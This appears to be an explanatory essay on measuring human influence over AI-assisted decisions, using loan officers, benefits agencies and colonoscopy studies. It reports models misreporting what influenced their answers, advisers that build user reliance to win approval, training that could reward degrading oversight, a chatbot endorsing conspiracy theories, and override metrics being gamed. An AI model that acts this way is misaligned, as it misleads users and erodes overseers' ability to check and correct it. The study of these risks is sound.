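Suppose the system recommends refusing every application with a score of 60 or more and approving the rest. The officer refused 40% of the applications with scores from 55 to 59 and 65% of those with scores from 60 to 64. On each side of the cutoff, her refusal rate rises by about one percentage point for each point of the score. The average scores of the two groups are 5 points apart, so differences between the applicants explain about 5 of the 25 percentage points between their refusal rates. The remaining 20 percentage points are the estimated effect, for applications near the cutoff, of the system recommending refusal instead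 of approval.

The researcher has to assume that nothing else changes at a score of 60. If the bank also requires a manager's signature from that score upward, the 20 points include the effect of that rule. The officer also must not be able to choose which side of 60 an application falls on. VioGén would be a poor candidate for this method, because Spanish police officers can redo the form until the software assigns the risk level they think is right.

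The officer normally sees a recommendation on both sides of the cutoff, so the comparison comes closest to revealing D(0), her unassisted decision, if the system displays a warning for scores of 60 or above and nothing for lower scores. The jump in her decisions at 60 then measures the effect of a warning compared with an empty box, although the empty box may itself reassure her.

The method can also miss most of the system's influence if the officer sees the score. She knows that 59 and 60 are almost the same, so she may treat those applicants alike while following the score closely for everyone else. There would be no jump at the cutoff, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that she ignores the system.

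### Running a model again without the human

People can influence a system's decisions too. Suppose the bank's system is a language model that reads the officer's notes. She writes that she has met an applicant and trusts him, and the model recommends approving his loan. To find out whether her note changed the recommendation, the bank can run the model again on the same file without the note.

If a model keeps no memory between runs, the bank can test it on the same file with and without the note, whereas Clara would remember the file the second time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the bank needs more than one run of each kind to estimate the kind of probabilities Dahl had to invent for Jones. If the model recommends approval in 70 of 100 runs with the note and in 20 of 100 without it, the note's M is 0.50 for this applicant, with a margin of error of about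 0.12.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used reruns in *Did the Model Use That?* to test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave a model a question with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. They recorded the model's answer, then removed the information and sampled four new answers.

| What the model did | How they classified the information |
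|---|---|
| Gave the suggested answer, but at most once in the four reruns | Influential |
| Gave the suggested answer, and again in at least three reruns | Not influential |
| Gave some other answer | Not influential |
| Gave the suggested answer, and again in exactly two reruns | Left out |

The model also had to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. Nine of eleven leading models named the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it was not influential. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own account of whether the officer's note mattered.

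Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on labels from the reruns. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions. One of these models, Qwen3-8B, improved from 0.49, about the same as guessing, to 0.86. Across several kinds of information, the trained model was still wrong in about one response in six.

Their classification is cruder than M because they sample only one answer with the information present. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 20% of the time whether or not anyone suggests it, so the suggestion's M is zero. When the model happens to give that answer, at most one of the four reruns will match it 82% of the time, and the test will wrongly classify the suggestion as influential. Sampling several answers with the suggestion present would reduce this error.

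The test also counts a suggestion as non-influential if it causes the model to switch to an answer other than the one suggested, as Dahl's request caused his son to go swimming. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can change an answer without the model adopting that information, and can reinforce an answer without changing it, but their definition covers only cases in which the model adopts the suggested answer.

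The bank still has to choose which comparison to make when it does reruns. It could delete the officer's note, or replace it with a neutral one or one in which she says she distrusts the applicant, and each choice could give a different M. If her manager also wrote a favorable note, and either note would have been enough on its own, deleting one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. The bank can detect this by also deleting both together.

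Long conversations are harder to rerun. Suppose the officer exchanges ten messages with the model, and the bank wants to know what would have happened without her first one. The model's first reply might have been different, and then she would have written a different second message. Rerunning the model can't show what that message would have been, so the bank again needs to know what a person would have done. If the model is an agent that changes files or sends emails, the bank also has to restore everything the first run changed before starting the second.

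A rerun also can't remove influence the officer had before the conversation began. If the bank trained the model on her past overrides, the model may approve the applicant because it has learned to decide as she does. It would do so with or without her note, so the note's M could be zero even though she shaped the decision.

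## From single decisions to a measure of human influence

With the right experiment, a bank can find out how often a recommendation changes a loan officer's decision. People who worry about the growing role of AI usually want to know something much larger, such as how much influence humans still have over a government or an economy. Dahl saw no valid way to add up the results for single decisions into a measure of overall influence.

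### A professor and a police department

Dahl asked whether he or the New Haven Police Department had more power. He could almost always get each of ten students to come to a Friday afternoon exam when they would rather have left for New York or Northampton. The police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal time limit.

Dahl's change in probability is larger, but the police probably deal with more students, and moving a car is a different response from sitting an exam. We could multiply the number of students by M. With 60 parked cars, the police would score 60 × 0.5 = 30 and Dahl about 10. But this assumes that one moved car counts as much as one exam. Dahl found no satisfying way to combine the scope, the number of respondents and the change in probability into a single scale.

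The scopes of two people's power, meaning the responses each can control, are hard to compare. Suppose Dahl can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while his neighbor can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl controls two responses and the neighbor one, but it isn't clear that Dahl's scope is greater. The narrowest rule he considered says that A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains everything in B's and at least one thing more. Respondents are also hard to compare, since getting 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is hardly equivalent to getting 49 senators to support it.

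Dahl concluded that researchers have to decide which cases are comparable based on what they want to find out. He thought it would be far-fetched to compare a British prime minister's power over tax bills with an American President's power over foreign policy, but less so if both cases concerned taxes. Researchers have to make this decision about the scope and the respondents, but not about the change in probability, M. If the scope and the respondents match, the actor with the higher M has more power.

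### Two agencies that swap places

Suppose two benefits agencies use a system that recommends whether to grant bus passes and disability pensions. A recommendation takes effect unless the staff change it.

| | Bus passes changed by staff | Pensions changed by staff | All decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 of 900 | 2 of 100 | 182 of 1,000 (18%) |
| South | 45 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 85 of 1,000 (9%) |

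If every decision counts equally, people have about twice as much influence in the North as in the South. But if a pension is worth 30 times as much money as a bus pass, and we weight the decisions accordingly, the North's share becomes (180 + 2 × 30) ÷ (900 + 100 × 30) = 6%, and the South's becomes (45 + 40 × 30) ÷ 3,900 = 32%. The South's share is larger whenever a pension counts for more than about 3.6 bus passes.

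Both weightings are reasonable. Counting every decision equally shows how many applicants got a different answer because of a human, while giving pensions more weight reflects the effect on livelihoods. Besides money, the weights could reflect how much harm a refusal can do before it is corrected, since a person refused a pension may lose their home in the meantime, while a person refused a bus pass can apply again next month.

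*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) warns that experts may override an AI system more often in high-stakes cases because they examine those cases more carefully, even if the system's output is no worse. It therefore recommends separating cases by level of risk. For the two agencies, this means reporting one rate for bus passes and another for pensions. Separate rates are more informative, but they don't determine which agency ranks first.

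A single figure for humanity's influence would require weights for every kind of decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a number from 0 to 1 for effective human agency, but only as shorthand, and leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest. The distribution matters because if ten executives controlled every important AI system, humans as a group would have plenty of influence even though most people had none.

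### Decisions that leave no row in the log

A log of recommendations contains only the decisions that someone set up as recommendations. Suppose a hiring system reduces 200 applicants for each job to a ranked shortlist of five, and a manager picks someone other than the system's first choice 60% of the time. That figure overstates her influence, because she never saw the other 195 applicants. Bachrach and Baratz made much the same criticism of counting proposals in New Haven.

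Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, call this agenda control. They distinguish it from removing people from decisions and from giving AI systems decision-making power of their own. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with his employer, the research organization RAND, Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three because people don't know about the options they have lost.

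The company could detect some of this by secretly adding one of the 195 rejected applicants, chosen at random, to the shortlist in each of 100 hirings. If the manager hires the added person 12 times, leaving that person off the list would have changed the result in those 12 hirings. Leaving off all 195 probably changes the result in many more.

The log also excludes decisions that people no longer review. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 loan applications and overrides 50 recommendations. The next year, the bank lets the system decide 800 routine applications alone, and the officer overrides 20 of the remaining 200. Her override rate doubles from 5% to 10%, although she changes 20 outcomes instead of 50.

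Some of the decisions missing from the log are ones people make themselves, such as which loans the system will handle. If the board votes to stop using the system for small businesses, that vote may change more outcomes than the officers do in a year. The log can therefore understate human influence as well as overstate it.

### A system that learns from its reviewers

Suppose loan officers at two banks override 5% of an AI system's recommendations in the first year, mostly to lend to fishermen, whose income is irregular but reliable. They override the system whenever they disagree with it. Three years later, the override rate at both banks is 1%. One bank has trained its system on the overrides, so the system now recommends lending to the fishermen. The other bank's system hasn't changed, but its officers have mostly stopped checking, and few fishermen get loans.

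The officers' preferences still shape decisions at the bank that retrained its system, much as a President's known views can stop a bill without a veto. The override rate can't distinguish this influence from deference, but withholding recommendations can. If each bank hides the recommendation from its officers in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, their decisions should differ from the stored recommendations in about 10 cases at the bank that retrained and about 50 at the other.

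The bank that retrained can also estimate how much the overrides affected the system by training a copy on the same data without them and running both versions on 1,000 new applications. If the two versions disagree about 40, the overrides account for those 40 recommendations. Some of that influence may come from officers who have since retired. If the current officers become more cautious about fishermen, the system's recommendations won't reflect that until the bank retrains it.

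A system trained to win approval might also succeed by making people more inclined to approve. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk. The person follows its advice in some fraction of cases, and this fraction, her reliance, changes after every message:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose she follows the advice 20% of the time, η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. After one message, her reliance is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27. If the messages continue, her reliance levels off at 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67%.

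In this model, a message can build reliance while recommending what she would have done anyway. The M of that message is zero and she has nothing to override, but later messages will have more power over her. Oberman proves that an adviser seeking approval does best by building reliance if it gives enough weight to future approval. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in conversations of 16 rounds but never in conversations of 15.

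This result concerns an ideal adviser in a deliberately simple model, which leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. Some evidence from real conversations suggests that approval is a poor safeguard. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in separate data from users who had rated Claude's responses, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

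*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if AI systems are trained on approvals from people whose judgment has deteriorated, the training could reward the systems for making oversight worse. It recommends checking approvals against independent measures of the quality of oversight. At the banks, the withheld cases could provide such a check.

### A baseline that moves

Seeing a recommendation to refuse raised Dora's refusal rate from 50% to 95%, an M of 0.45. Suppose that was five years ago, and that after reading the system's recommendations since then, she would now refuse 80% of similar applications on her own. If she still refuses 95% when the system recommends it, M is now 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The system seems to have lost two-thirds of its power, but perhaps only because she has adopted its standards.

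A bank deciding whether to turn the system off tomorrow needs the 0.15, because Dora would decide as she does now. Someone who wants to know how five years with the system changed lending needs the older baseline, which Oberman's index of lost power also uses. The index compares what a person could have achieved had she never met the adviser with what she can expect to achieve now. Oberman acknowledges as a limitation that her unassisted skills may decline with disuse while the index keeps comparing her with the person she was at the start.

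Some of the best evidence on such changes comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out changes in the patients or the workload. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

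A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. Given the margin of error, the rate could still have dropped to about 23%. Each doctor did only 69 to 312 colonoscopies with AI, so years of use might have a different effect.

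Practice with AI may even improve unassisted work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later did better in colonoscopies than those who learned without it. The study looked back at only six doctors, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

There is less evidence on changes in opinion than on changes in skill. Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted and then acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, but we don't know what these users would have believed without Claude. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go.

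A bank can detect a moving baseline by keeping a set of old applications, with the decisions officers made before the system arrived. Each year, it mixes some of these into the ordinary work and shows no recommendation. Together with the other measurements, this separates three reasons why overrides might fall:

| What happened | Override rate | Disagreement when the recommendation is hidden | Decisions on the old applications |
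|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned the officers' standards | Falls | Falls | Stay the same |
| The officers began to defer | Falls | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| The officers adopted the system's standards | Falls | Falls | Move toward the system's |

All three may happen at once, and officers' standards can also change for other reasons, such as a recession. Comparing these officers with officers at a bank without the system would help show how much of the change a recession explains.

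### Why people want a measure for a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought.
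2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever it does the work better or more cheaply.
3. The less these systems need people, the less reason they will have to serve them.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes the others harder to defend. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to change the laws.
5. People could eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

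A state that depends on taxes from AI companies, for example, may have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxes from their wages.

The third step is probably the most disputable. Retired people don't work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in states that still depend on workers, and that nobody has yet seen a state that needs no human labor. That makes the step hard to test in advance.

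In Dahl's terms, being needed is part of the base of people's power. Override rates wouldn't show whether people were losing that base, because loan officers could keep overriding 5% of recommendations while the rest of the economy needed fewer and fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want measures for whole systems. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of popular content that people created, and for politics, the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that we often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a whole system serves people.

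These figures mostly describe how much people use AI, which isn't the same as how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. If AI writes all of everyone's code, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting more of what they want. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in society, which need the same careful interpretation.

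Moon and Boudreaux propose looking at which coalitions can settle a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can together determine the outcome, and minimal if it needs every member to do so. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. This works for many kinds of institution, but if a bank's formal rules determine who counts as decisive, the measure can't distinguish Clara from Dora, just as the Shapley-Shubik index can't.

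*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. The results can help someone choose an assistant, but they describe the model's behavior, not the institution using it. For example, a bank could install the best-scoring assistant and still give its officers only 30 seconds to review each application.

### Rewarding the number

If a regulator rewards banks for a high override rate, the banks have a reason to raise it. Suppose officers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations. The bank could have its system recommend the wrong decision in 30 obvious cases, which the officers then correct. The rate rises from 2% to 5%, and every applicant gets the same answer as before. A manager could also tell officers to override at least one recommendation in twenty, and the officers would probably choose the cases where an override matters least.

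*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. It recommends also reading individual cases and checking how much time reviewers spend and why they reject recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for written reasons for both agreement and disagreement, so that accepting a recommendation doesn't take less paperwork than overriding it. It also suggests auditing a sample of agreements and making sure that overriding doesn't hurt the careers of people whose employers measure their speed.

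M can be manipulated, though less easily than the override rate. A bank that wanted its system to seem less powerful could train officers in the system's rules. They would then make the same decisions with or without the recommendation, and M would be close to zero. The old applications could be used to detect this, as long as someone outside the bank kept them and chose when to use them.

### The same decisions, year after year

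Dahl's problem was comparing different kinds of power, so a regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by measuring only one kind, such as power over personal loans under €10,000. Every year, it could have banks withhold the AI's recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen cases. If the M of a recommendation to refuse rises from 0.10 to 0.30, that recommendation has gained power over these decisions, however we would weight bus passes against pensions. RAND also emphasizes trends, and suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task it handles.

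The people making the decisions have to stay comparable too. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 36.3% after it was taken away. Most of that rise reflects a change in who did the examinations, because the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few in the final phase. If all seven had kept their starting rates, the figure would still have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' analysis, which accounts for who did each examination, found no significant change.

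The ratings data in Sharma and colleagues' study have a similar weakness. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why. Different users may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Narrow measures can sometimes support a broader conclusion without a common scale. If human influence decreases in decisions about loans, pensions and hiring, its average over the three decreases whatever weights we use, as long as the weights stay the same from year to year. If it decreases for loans and pensions but increases for hiring, whether the average decreases depends on the weights. Dahl's narrowest rule for comparing scopes works the same way. Oberman also begins with a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, because a rich person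 who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere each have an advantage the other lacks.

Even if all three measures fall, they cover only loans, pensions and hiring, and someone has to choose what to measure before knowing where influence will change. It also helps to start measuring before the system is introduced. A bank that starts in its fifth year of using the system can detect any change from then on, but it can't go back and ask its officers how they would have decided in the first year.
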